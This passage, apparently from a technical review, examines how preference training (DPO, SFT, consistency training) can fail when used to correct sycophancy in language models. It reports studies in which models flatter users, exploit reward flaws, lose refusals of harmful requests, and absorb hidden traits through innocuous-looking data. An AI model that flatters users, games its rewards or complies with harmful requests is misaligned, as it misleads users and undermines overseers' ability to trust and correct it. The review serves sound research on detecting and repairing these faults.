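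The assumption of small leads is a more serious restriction for anyone correcting a single fault. In the worked example, the corrected answer is only slightly better on average, as in a noisy collection of human preferences, and the typical score *βθ*·Δ is about 0.2, small enough for the straight line to be a good approximation. In deliberately made sycophancy pairs, by contrast, the corrected answer names the right city every time, so its average lead in quality is about as large as the typical difference. Raising the quality lead from 0.10 to 1 gives scores near 2, where the approximation is no longer good.

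On such clean data, the exact loss has no minimum in the log-linear model. Once a set of weights ranks every pair correctly, doubling the weights always lowers the loss, so they keep growing until training ends. This is consistent with the increase in section headings from 6 to 81 that Geng and colleagues observed. We can still use the formula to identify which differences will gain weight, but not to predict how much.

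### Adding ties

As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose adding ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features. For the London prompt, a tie could pair "It's Paris" with a correct three-sentence answer. The developer randomly chooses which answer in each tie to label as preferred and trains with the ordinary DPO loss.

When two answers are tied and the label is random, training pushes the model towards scoring them equally, and no further. Suppose the model scores the longer answer 1 higher than the shorter one. The loss is 0.31 if the longer answer is labelled as better and 1.31 if the shorter one is. The average loss is 0.81, compared with 0.69 if the model scored the two answers equally.

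In the formula, ties contribute nothing to *μ*, because their differences average zero. They add only to the entry of Σ for the spurious feature. If half the data are ties with a length difference of plus or minus 1, the equations become

$$0.5\,a + 0.1\,b = 0.10, \qquad 0.1\,a + 1.0\,b = 0.05$$

The weight on length falls from 0.0625 to about 0.031, and the weight on quality rises from 0.1875 to about 0.194. The weight on quality would have been 0.20 if length had played no part in training, so the ties also remove part of the distortion in that weight. When the length lead reverses, the average score now drops by 15% instead of 29%.

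Moya and colleagues tested ties on a small neural network whose inputs were causal and spurious features mixed together by a fixed random function. They measured how often it picked the better item when the spurious features favoured the worse one. Without ties, accuracy stayed near 25% as the number of training pairs grew from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy rose to about 70%, though ties helped only with larger datasets. The network still relied on the spurious features, as its accuracy was about 45 percentage points higher when they favoured the better item than when they favoured the worse one, compared with 70 points without ties.

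In their language-model experiment, Moya and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct choose the better of two hotels from short descriptions. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better. Street number, lobby size, building age and a few other spurious attributes did not affect quality, but had a correlation of 0.99 with it in the 5,000 training pairs. The model was then tested with this correlation kept, removed and reversed. In the informative ties, one hotel had the best spurious attributes and the other had the worst. In the uninformative ties, the spurious attributes still followed the slight remaining difference in quality.

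| Training data | Correlation kept | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.25% | 74.00% | 64.20% |
| With 30% uninformative ties | 91.20% | 81.85% | 76.90% |
| With 30% informative ties | 92.40% | 82.85% | 86.70% |

The models with ties saw more data, but both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, so the advantage of informative ties in the last column must come from their content. In a separate series of runs, making ties just 10% of the data raised accuracy under reversal by 11.4 points, and making them half raised it by 22.3 points.

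Puzzlingly, the model with informative ties did better when the correlation was reversed than when it was absent. Any leftover reliance on lobby size should have made it do worse when the correlation was reversed, and a model that ignored lobby size should have scored about the same on both tests. The experiment also provides little evidence about other model sizes or more realistic attributes, since it used one model with a billion parameters and artificial attributes that a person could list in advance.

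Ties have a practical advantage over balancing by hand because they reduce the weight of any spurious feature on which the tied answers differ, even one the developer hasn't thought of. But somebody has to judge that the two answers are equally good. Approximate equality is enough if the difference in quality is small compared with the spurious difference. However, a judge who likes long answers will call a long answer equal to a slightly better short one, and these ties will make the model undervalue quality. Moya and colleagues offer no general method for finding ties at scale.

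### Pairs whose answers come from different models

Real pairs rarely come with a list of their spurious features, but researchers can measure how easily the two sides can be told apart. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, did this for pairs meant to make models refuse harmful requests. They gave six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a round of SFT that included safety data. They then applied DPO with 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, varying only the source of the answers. To measure safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o rated the replies from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of replies with the worst rating.

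| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Attack success, average of six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, highest reward score | Model's own, lowest reward score | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best of 11 models, by reward score | Worst of the 11 | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original pair, labelled by people | Original pair, labelled by people | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best of 6 similar models, by reward score | Worst of the 6 | 28% | 3–45% |
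| GPT-4o | Model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Larger open model | Model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Chosen by people, from the dataset | Model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

The last three recipes gave much worse results than the others for every model. In all three, the preferred answer comes from one writer and the rejected answer from another, so every difference between the writers' styles is a mean spurious bias. During training on the GPT-4o pairs, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's answers from the model's own with hardly any overlap. The preferred and rejected answers were harder to separate when the model had written both.

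Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO learned to recognize the writer instead of learning to be safe. Another possible explanation is that the pairs taught the models to stop refusing. The models had already had some safety training, so some of their own answers were probably refusals, and these three recipes label the model's own answer as rejected regardless of its content. The other synthetic recipes guard against this by using a reward model to choose between the answers. The comparison with the largest effect therefore changes both the writer and the labelling method.

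The comparison between the model's own answers and the best and worst of 11 models' answers is fairer, since a reward model labelled both sets. The model's own answers have a smaller advantage in this comparison, and it depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues also counted successful attacks by a cruder method that looks for typical refusal phrases. By that count, training on the 11-model mixture made all six models at least as safe as training on their own answers did. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, because a reply can be harmless without containing a refusal, but the ranking of these two recipes is less certain than the failure of the bottom three.

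Across all the datasets, safety was best when the pairs were moderately separable. When the classifier could hardly distinguish the two sides, the pairs may have contained too little information about safety or had inconsistent labels. This pattern fits the earlier finding of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues that DPO did badly with fresh answers by GPT-4-turbo and somewhat better with light revisions.

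Wang and colleagues then tried to find the responsible feature, using pairs that each contained the dataset's preferred answer and a model's own. The attack success rate for these pairs was 51%. It was 49% after matching the average length of the two sides, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equally relevant answers. With 100 requests, none of these differs clearly from 51%. The three most obvious features were therefore not responsible, at least on their own, and a developer who had balanced the pairs for all three might well have considered them free of incidental differences.

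### Injecting the spurious feature on purpose

A more controlled approach is to plant a known feature in the training pairs and measure its effect. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) does this with three Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one dataset, the preferred answers to questions about a passage contained a date and the rejected ones did not. The study planted such patterns in either 10% or 90% of the pairs and compared SFT, DPO and KTO, a related method that learns from answers labelled individually as good or bad. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models, first with 10% and then with 90% of the pairs affected.

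| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain certain words | 55% → 57% | 78% → 78% | 80% → 81% |
| Mathematics: all correct answers between 1 and 5 | 54% → 64% | 79% → 78% | 80% → 75% |
| Passage: correct answers contain a date | 40% → 42% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 32% |
| Passage: answers found only late in the text | 44% → 32% | 31% → 30% | 30% → 29% |
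| Passage: correct answer is always "no answer" | 47% → 11% | 31% → 28% | 31% → 20% |

Planted words and dates made almost no difference to accuracy. The large losses came from datasets that covered only a narrow part of the task, and these losses were largest for SFT. A model trained mostly on examples where "no answer" is correct learns to give that response.

DPO may look robust here only because it changed the models very little. Shuieh and colleagues trained with DPO for one pass through the data, and with SFT for three passes at a learning rate nearly seven times higher. DPO's accuracy on the passage questions was close to 30% whatever the planted pattern, as one would expect if training had barely changed the models. Comparing these scores with those of the untrained models would show whether it had.

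Accuracy is also a poor measure of a planted habit, because a model could learn to put a date in every answer and still answer correctly. Shuieh and colleagues would have had to count the dates to detect the habit.

### Biases in the model that judges the answers

Developers often use a reward model or another language model to judge which of two answers is better, so any bias in that model enters the labels. Ordinary reward models learn from pairs with the same kind of loss as DPO, so Moya and colleagues' analysis covers them too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, 2025) tested four reward models and three language-model judges for five biases: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each bias, they made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that trait, asked three people to judge every pair, and compared the majority's choice with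 each model's.

The models preferred the answer with the exaggerated trait more than 60% of the time and disagreed with people in about 40% of cases. The presence of a trait correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. For sycophancy, people chose the flattering answer about 50% of the time and the reward models chose it about as often, but the language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85% of the time. A developer who uses such a judge to label pairs for correcting sycophancy may get labels that favour flattering answers.

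Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs and found the kind of imbalance the formula describes. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, people preferred it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. This doesn't prove the imbalance caused the reward models' bias, since lists may have made some of those answers better.

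To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues created counterfactual pairs from training pairs in which neither answer showed the trait. They had GPT-4o add the trait to the rejected answer, then trained the reward models to prefer the original chosen answer to the altered one. The models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The gap between how often models and people preferred the exaggerated trait fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

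The average includes both decreases and increases in disagreement. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the rises to overcorrection. Before the additional training, the reward models had chosen the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, and training on the new pairs made them choose it even less often.

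In the worked example, a small share of counterfactual pairs is enough to reverse the model's bias. Unlike a tie, a counterfactual pair lowers *μ* for the feature, because the losing answer always has the trait. Suppose the developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in length by 1, and the longer answer always loses. When these pairs make up 3% of the data, the weight on length falls from 0.0625 to almost exactly zero. At 5% it is −0.045, so the model penalises longer answers. A developer who uses counterfactual pairs has to name the feature, know which way the model is biased, and use measurements to decide when to stop adding pairs.

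### The rewriter's own style

In counterfactual pairs and light revisions, the model that does the rewriting is another source of bias. If GPT-4o turns a sycophantic answer into an honest one, it may also tidy the grammar, remove slang, lengthen sentences and add phrases it uses often. Only the corrected answer in each pair then has GPT-4o's style. This makes the mean spurious bias in the formula as large as possible, because the difference in style points the same way in every pair.

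In 2025, Reber, Richardson and colleagues addressed this problem with RATE, a method for testing reward models. As Bharadwaj and colleagues describe it, a language model rewrites an answer to add the trait, then rewrites the result to remove it. The method compares these two rewrites with each other and leaves out the original answer. Both texts have passed through the rewriter, so the incidental changes it tends to make should appear in both and largely cancel out.

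A developer could make training pairs in the same way. Given "Yes, you're right! The capital of France is London", the rewriter would produce an honest answer, then rewrite that answer to be sycophantic, and the two rewrites would form the pair. The rewriter's effects cancel only approximately, because the sycophantic answer has been rewritten twice and the honest one once, and the rewriter's style may differ when it produces sycophantic text. The wrong answer is also no longer in the trained model's own words, so the pair loses the main advantage of on-policy data.

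Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to build their test pairs but not their training pairs. In the training pairs, GPT-4o rewrote only the rejected answer, so its style appeared only in rejected answers. The reward models may therefore have learned partly to mark down text by GPT-4o. The test pairs couldn't have revealed this because both answers were rewrites.

### Traits that no reader can see

All these remedies depend on the incidental difference being visible in the text, but Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that it may not be. They made a language model favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything that didn't fit the required format. They then used SFT to train a copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal much more often after this training, although the data never mentioned owls.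 The transfer generally failed when the two models had different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry a pattern that affects only models with similar weights.

These experiments used demonstrations, so they don't show how strong the effect is in DPO, where the rejected answer might cancel some of it. If both answers come from the same model under the same instructions, both should contain any hidden pattern. Opposed prompts offer less protection because the instructions differ, even though the model is the same. Whatever else those instructions change in the model could pass into the pairs, and neither a judge of ties nor a rewriter would have anything to look for.

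## How training on pairs can reduce general performance

Training on pairs can damage a model even after a developer has removed every incidental difference between the paired answers. DPO can make the corrected answer less likely, and training on answers from another source can weaken abilities unrelated to the fault. Training can also create a new fault or strengthen an old one.

### Likelihood displacement

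The DPO loss depends only on how much the corrected answer's lead in log-probability over the wrong answer has grown during training. Suppose the corrected answer starts with a log-probability of −10 and the wrong answer with −11, and training moves them to −12 and −20. The lead grows from 1 to 8, a gain of 7, and with *β* at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.403. But the corrected answer is now about 7.4 times less likely than before, and the loss fell only because the wrong answer became about 8,100 times less likely.

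Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this likelihood displacement. They define it as a fall in the average log-probability of the corrected answers while the loss also falls. It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier works on it. It can also start late, so a developer who checks only the first training steps could miss it. In the training curves in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the preferred answer's log-probability rises slowly at first and then declines, while the rejected answer's falls throughout.

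Displacement is sometimes harmless. An answer with a log-probability of −10 already had only about one chance in 22,000 of appearing word for word, and users won't notice if probability moves from "The capital of France is Paris" to "It's Paris". Razin and colleagues call this kind of displacement benign, and call it catastrophic when the probability moves to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning.

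### Where the probability goes

The simplest case is a pair of one-token answers. Each token's score is the inner product of the final residual stream vector and a vector stored for that token. DPO moves the residual stream vector towards the corrected token's stored vector and away from the wrong token's. This also raises the score of every other token whose stored vector points in the same direction as the difference between those two stored vectors (corrected minus wrong).

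A toy model with a single number in place of each vector shows how training on pairs can go wrong. Let the stored numbers for Yes, No and Never be 1, −1 and −1.5, and let the model's number start at −1. Training on a pair that prefers No to Never raises the model's number, because −1 minus −1.5 is positive.

| Token | Stored number | Probability when the model's number is −1 | Probability when it is 1 |
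|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 5% | 82% |
| No | −1 | 36% | 11% |
| Never | −1.5 | 59% | 7% |

Training on the pair has made "No" more likely than "Never", as intended, but the model now answers "Yes". The negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share largely cancels in the subtraction, and what remains points towards "Yes".

Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They used SFT to make the preferred token likely and then applied DPO to a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and Yes was among the tokens that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this displacement was benign because the tokens with notable gains were variants such as lowercase "yes".

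For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the CHES score. Let *H<sub>w</sub>* be the sum of the model's final-layer vectors over all positions in the corrected answer, and *H<sub>l</sub>* the same sum for the wrong answer. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

Researchers tested whether the score predicts a fall in the corrected answer's probability by training models on sets of 512 pairs taken from five points in the ranking. The higher the score, the further the corrected answers' log-probability fell, and for the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall. How similar two answers look is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the pair is dangerous to train on.

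The score also depends on answer length. The corrected answer was often longer than the wrong one in low-scoring pairs and shorter in high-scoring pairs. Keeping only the low-scoring pairs would therefore teach the model to prefer long answers, so Razin and colleagues normalise the score for length before using it to filter pairs.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting fewer refusals

The study's most worrying result comes from safety training. For each unsafe prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from the model they were about to train. A judge model identified which answers were refusals, and these were preferred. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose between them. The models already refused most of the prompts, so both answers were refusals in over 70% of the pairs.

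DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. These rates are for the training prompts, but the drops on held-out prompts were similar. As with No and Never, training to prefer one refusal to another moved probability towards compliance. Training only on pairs with two refusals, or only on pairs with two compliant answers, also reduced refusals.

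The same thing could happen with sycophancy. Suppose a developer samples two answers to each prompt and has a judge pick the better one. If the model already resists most false beliefs, both answers in many pairs will be Paris, and training on those pairs could make London more likely. Sampling the answers from the model itself doesn't prevent this, since all the answers in the refusal experiment were also on-policy.

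### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) attribute displacement to what they call the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of a token in an answer, the softmax function raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token gains the most.

The table shows one such push, first against an unlikely token and then against the most likely one. It assumes a step size of one, so the score of every other token rises by that token's probability.

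| Token | Before | After a push against D | After a push against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 89.0% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4% | 2.1% | 4.7% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

Pushing down D, which already had a low probability, nearly halves the probabilities of B and C and makes A even more dominant. This happens even if C is the start of the corrected answer. Pushing down A raises the probabilities of all the others.

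DPO also raises the probability of the corrected answer. At the first token where the two answers differ, the upward and downward updates act on the same probabilities, and the squeezing effect cancels. After that, the text before each token differs between the answers, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

Ren and Sutherland tested this on small Pythia and Qwen models with 5,000 pairs written by people or other models. During DPO, almost every answer they tracked became less likely, including rephrasings of the corrected one. The exception was a text made by taking the model's most likely token at each position of the corrected answer. Its log-likelihood rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a larger rise than SFT had produced in the corrected answers (−130 to −90). *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same pattern in models that process images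 and text, where squeezing occurs when the rejected answer is an "easy negative", one the model already separates easily from the preferred answer.

This matters for sycophancy because the model's most likely answer may be the sycophantic one. If another model wrote the wrong answers, their wording may already be improbable for the model being trained. Training that makes this wording even less probable could then shift probability to the model's own sycophantic reply, such as "Yes, you're right!". Sampling the wrong answers from the model being trained avoids this, because training then lowers the probability of replies that the model actually produces.

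The two explanations are compatible, and Ren and Sutherland say that Razin and colleagues' conclusions agree with their own. The first concerns pairs whose answers are too similar inside the model, and the second concerns wrong answers that are too unlikely. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adds evidence for the first. A single training step on one pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the preferred one, and hardly affected unrelated answers. If changes in probability spread to similar answers, making a wrong answer less likely will also make a corrected answer that resembles it less likely.

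### Keeping the corrected answer likely

A developer can prevent much of this by adding an SFT term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the example where the corrected answer's log-probability fell from −10 to −12, the DPO part of the loss dropped by 0.29. The new term rises by 2*λ* over the same change, so if *λ* is above 0.145, the total loss increases and training no longer favours that change. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the fall in refusals.

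Razin and colleagues also filtered the pairs, keeping only the 5% with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and this raised refusal rates more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The filter mostly removed pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers. For sycophancy, a developer may get much of the benefit without computing scores, by discarding pairs in which both answers are sycophantic or neither is.

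DPO always pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal force. With APO-zero, one of the anchored preference optimization losses, the push on an answer weakens as that answer moves away from its reference probability. If the gains are −2 for the corrected answer and −9 for the wrong one, and *β* is 0.1, the upward push is about 20% stronger than the downward push. This reduces the risk of displacement but doesn't remove it. When both gains are small, APO-zero depends almost entirely on the difference between them, as DPO does.

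APO-zero is meant for corrected answers that are better than what the model would write. When they are worse, APO-down, a variant from the same family, lowers the probabilities of both answers, but lowers the wrong answer's by more. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that APO-zero outperformed DPO on lightly revised pairs, but this advantage may not all come from preventing displacement, since they changed the whole loss.

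As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the corrected and the wrong answers before DPO. This makes the wrong answers more likely, so pushing them down during DPO causes less squeezing. They compared the resulting models with ones that had ordinary SFT before DPO. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred the new method's answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. Before DPO, the new models lost slightly more than half of the comparisons because they had just been trained on worse answers. Using this method to correct a fault means first teaching the model that fault, then relying on DPO to remove it. Sampling wrong answers from a model that already has the fault seems safer.

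Researchers are still looking for better remedies. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to directions of high curvature in the loss, and proposes a training method that limits movement along them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

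### Forgetting caused by off-policy answers

Training can also weaken abilities that no pair mentions, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The risk is greatest when the answers come from another source. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

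Suppose a user suggests London and the model agrees 60% of the time. It replies "It's Paris" 30% of the time, "Actually, it's Paris" 9% of the time, and with a polished paragraph about Paris 1% of the time. If a developer samples from the model and keeps only the correct answers, these three replies make up 75%, 22.5% and 2.5% of the sample. A model trained to match those proportions would be right every time, and its divergence from the original would be log 2.5, or 0.92. If the demonstrations were instead all polished paragraphs from another model, the trained model would also be right every time, but its divergence would be log 100, or 4.6.

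Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the first method gives the smallest divergence of any set of probabilities that is always correct. Reinforcement learning similarly samples answers from the model at every step and makes the successful ones more likely, so it tends to find a solution near the starting point. SFT instead moves the model toward the demonstrations, even if they are far from that point.

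They first tested whether this distance predicts forgetting in a small network that could classify images of digits as odd or even and recognise clothing. As they trained it further on the digits, its divergence from the original network on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. No measure of change in the weights or activations accounted for more than 58%. When they chose digit labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

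Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the benchmark scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them as it improved the new task. The divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers don't know why a large shift on one task disrupts others.

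In one comparison, they trained a model on science questions with SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers from outside sources. This caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Reinforcement learning from correct answers alone caused about as little forgetting as a version that also learned from incorrect ones. So sampling answers from the model reduced forgetting, while adding incorrect answers made little difference. DPO's reference model might have reduced forgetting too, but this experiment didn't test it.

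### Fresh answers from the model itself

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on more tasks. The SFT answers came from a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle. In the table, the gain is the rise in accuracy on the trained task. The loss is the average fall on the other tasks, which included mathematics and safety, so a negative loss is an improvement.

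| Model | Trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss | RL gain | RL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

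Losses this large are partly due to how strongly the model was trained. In separate runs, a smaller learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the trained task, even with more passes through the data.

Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting when they sampled the answers only once, before training. The model changes as it learns, so those answers become off-policy. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass, SFT caused mild forgetting or none, and it matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the larger model's answers. For a developer correcting sycophancy, this suggests generating a new batch of pairs after every pass instead of reusing the first one, though Chen and colleagues tested SFT and not DPO.

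*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) describes a way to train on-policy when the developer has only demonstrations from another source. One copy of the model, the teacher, receives the prompt and a demonstration of a good answer. A second copy, the student, receives only the prompt and writes its own answer. At each token of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. If the student begins "Yes, you're right!", it learns how the teacher would continue from those words, which it could not learn from a fixed demonstration.

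In the experiment described there, one model learned three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones or unrelated abilities. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that this method uses the teacher's probabilities as the student's entire target, and proposes limiting how far the student follows them. The teacher is the same model shown a demonstration, so the method can correct sycophancy only if the demonstration is enough to make the model resist the user.

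### Drift penalties and ordinary examples

The evidence is mixed on whether penalising divergence from the original model reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty, and the balance between learning and forgetting was about the same except for the Llama models on IFEval. They also report that divergence and forgetting were not always linked in their experiments. These results show that reinforcement learning can do without the penalty, but not that it would be useless in SFT or DPO, where off-policy answers pull the model further from the original.

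DPO's constant *β* is a weak substitute for such a penalty. The loss compares the model with the reference model only on the two answers in each pair, so it doesn't measure changes in the model's answers to unrelated questions. A developer could add a KL term computed on ordinary prompts to penalise those changes.

Mixing ordinary examples into the training data can reduce the harm to general performance. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that training GPT-3 on human preferences lowered its scores on several public benchmarks. Also training the model on some of its original training text reduced these drops more than strengthening the KL penalty did.

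When the pairs teach a model to correct users, the ordinary examples should include users who are right. Ren and Sutherland found that SFT on the answer to one question also makes that answer more likely as a reply to other questions in the training set. A model trained on thousands of replies beginning "No, the capital of" may start to give such replies when the user has made no mistake.

### Learning from someone else's corrections

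*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) describes two further weaknesses of training on correction traces. The first is that the model learns to repair the mistakes in the traces, but in use it has to repair its own, which may be of a different kind. Even errors collected from the model become outdated as training changes it.

The second weakness is that models can collapse into making one kind of correction. Models trained by SFT on traces tended to make very small edits to their first answers, or none at all. This fits much of the training data and avoids spoiling right answers, but it rarely fixes wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar weakness, because a model can earn the full reward by learning to give a better first answer and then leaving it unchanged.

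Their method, SCoRe, trains the model on its own attempts in two stages. The first stage rewards a better second answer while a KL penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model can't learn to give the same answer twice. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus when the second corrects the first. After training, the model's second attempts at competition mathematics were better on average than its first, whereas the original model's had been worse. The models tested are now old, but any developer who trains on fixed traces faces the same two problems.

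### New faults from a narrow change

Training a model to change its style can create a new fault. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had a language model rewrite ordinary answers to sound warmer while keeping the facts the same, then trained five models on the rewrites with SFT. The trained models became more sycophantic and made more errors, and the rise in errors was largest when the user expressed sadness.

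Fine-tuning of any kind might have caused this, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on colder rewrites of the same answers. Those models made about as many errors as the original models, or fewer. Most of the warm models scored about the same as before on general benchmarks, which is evidence against a broad loss of ability. The most likely explanation is that warmth and agreement often appear together in the text models learn from, so training one strengthens the other. Training against sycophancy could therefore make a model curt or needlessly critical, and developers should check for this.

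### Consistency training on a model that already has the fault

A developer can also try to remove sycophancy by training a model to give the same answer whether or not the user states a belief. In bias-augmented consistency training, the model first answers a plain question. The developer then adds the user's belief to the prompt and uses SFT to train the model to give its earlier answer. Activation consistency training instead trains the model so that its residual stream activations on the second prompt match those on the first. Neither method needs anyone to label the answers.

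Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested these two methods and five others on 108 models with deliberately induced faults. To induce sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which the user proposed a correct solution to a mathematics problem and the model confirmed it. The trained models then confirmed wrong solutions as well.

Most of the methods then made the sycophancy worse. Across the methods that generate new training answers and the activation method, about a quarter of runs reduced it. Activation consistency training raised the rate by 18.8 percentage points on average and lowered it in 2 of 20 runs. Bias-augmented training raised it by 10 points on average, though the mix of increases and decreases across runs could have been due to chance. Yet these two methods cut reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task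 is scored, by 55 and 49 points respectively.

Africa and Mani's explanation is that sycophancy is a stable habit, while reward hacking takes many forms. Training a model to be consistent strengthens whatever it already does consistently. Their sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to the plain prompts, so the training targets already contained sycophancy. Earlier studies had found that consistency training reduces sycophancy, but they started from ordinary models whose answers to plain prompts were mostly sound. The starting model mattered in this study too. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but fell by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned versions.

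As a control, they trained models on a single answer of their own to each prompt, without selection or revision. Sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points), so training on a model's own answers is not enough to entrench the fault, and the harm seems to come from the selection or revision step. Sycophancy also rose when they used an outside reward model to choose the answers, so a developer who selects among a model's own answers needs a judge that can detect the fault.

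Consistency training also had the side effect of making the models more compliant with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, a test of such compliance, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs.

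## What activation steering does and what its vectors contain

To steer a model, the developer adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the residual stream vector at one token position, *v* is the steering vector and *α* is the steering coefficient. A positive coefficient pushes the model towards the behaviour *v* represents, a negative one pushes it away, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

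The effect of a coefficient depends on the lengths of *v* and *h*, so *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) also reports the length of the added vector as a share of the typical length of *h*. If *v* has length 5 and *h* typically has length 50, a coefficient of 1 is a shift of 10%. Residual stream vectors tend to grow from layer to layer, so adding the same vector near the end of the model might be a shift of only 2.5%.

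### Contrastive activation addition step by step

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a common way to find *v*. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, developed it on Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions. The London prompt would become "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London. (A) Paris (B) London", and the two sides of the pair would differ only in the letter at the end. The developer then proceeds as follows:

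1. Run the model on each question twice, once ending with the letter of the corrected answer and once with the letter of the wrong answer.
2. Record the residual stream at the position of that letter.
3. Subtract the wrong side's vector from the corrected side's, and average the differences over all pairs.
4. Try the result at each layer on held-out questions, with coefficients of 1 and −1, and keep the layer where it has the largest effect.
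5. Choose a coefficient that changes the behaviour without spoiling the text.
6. While the model writes, add *αv* at every token position after the prompt.

The third step, for *N* pairs, is

$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[ h(x_i, y_{w,i}) - h(x_i, y_{l,i}) \big]$$

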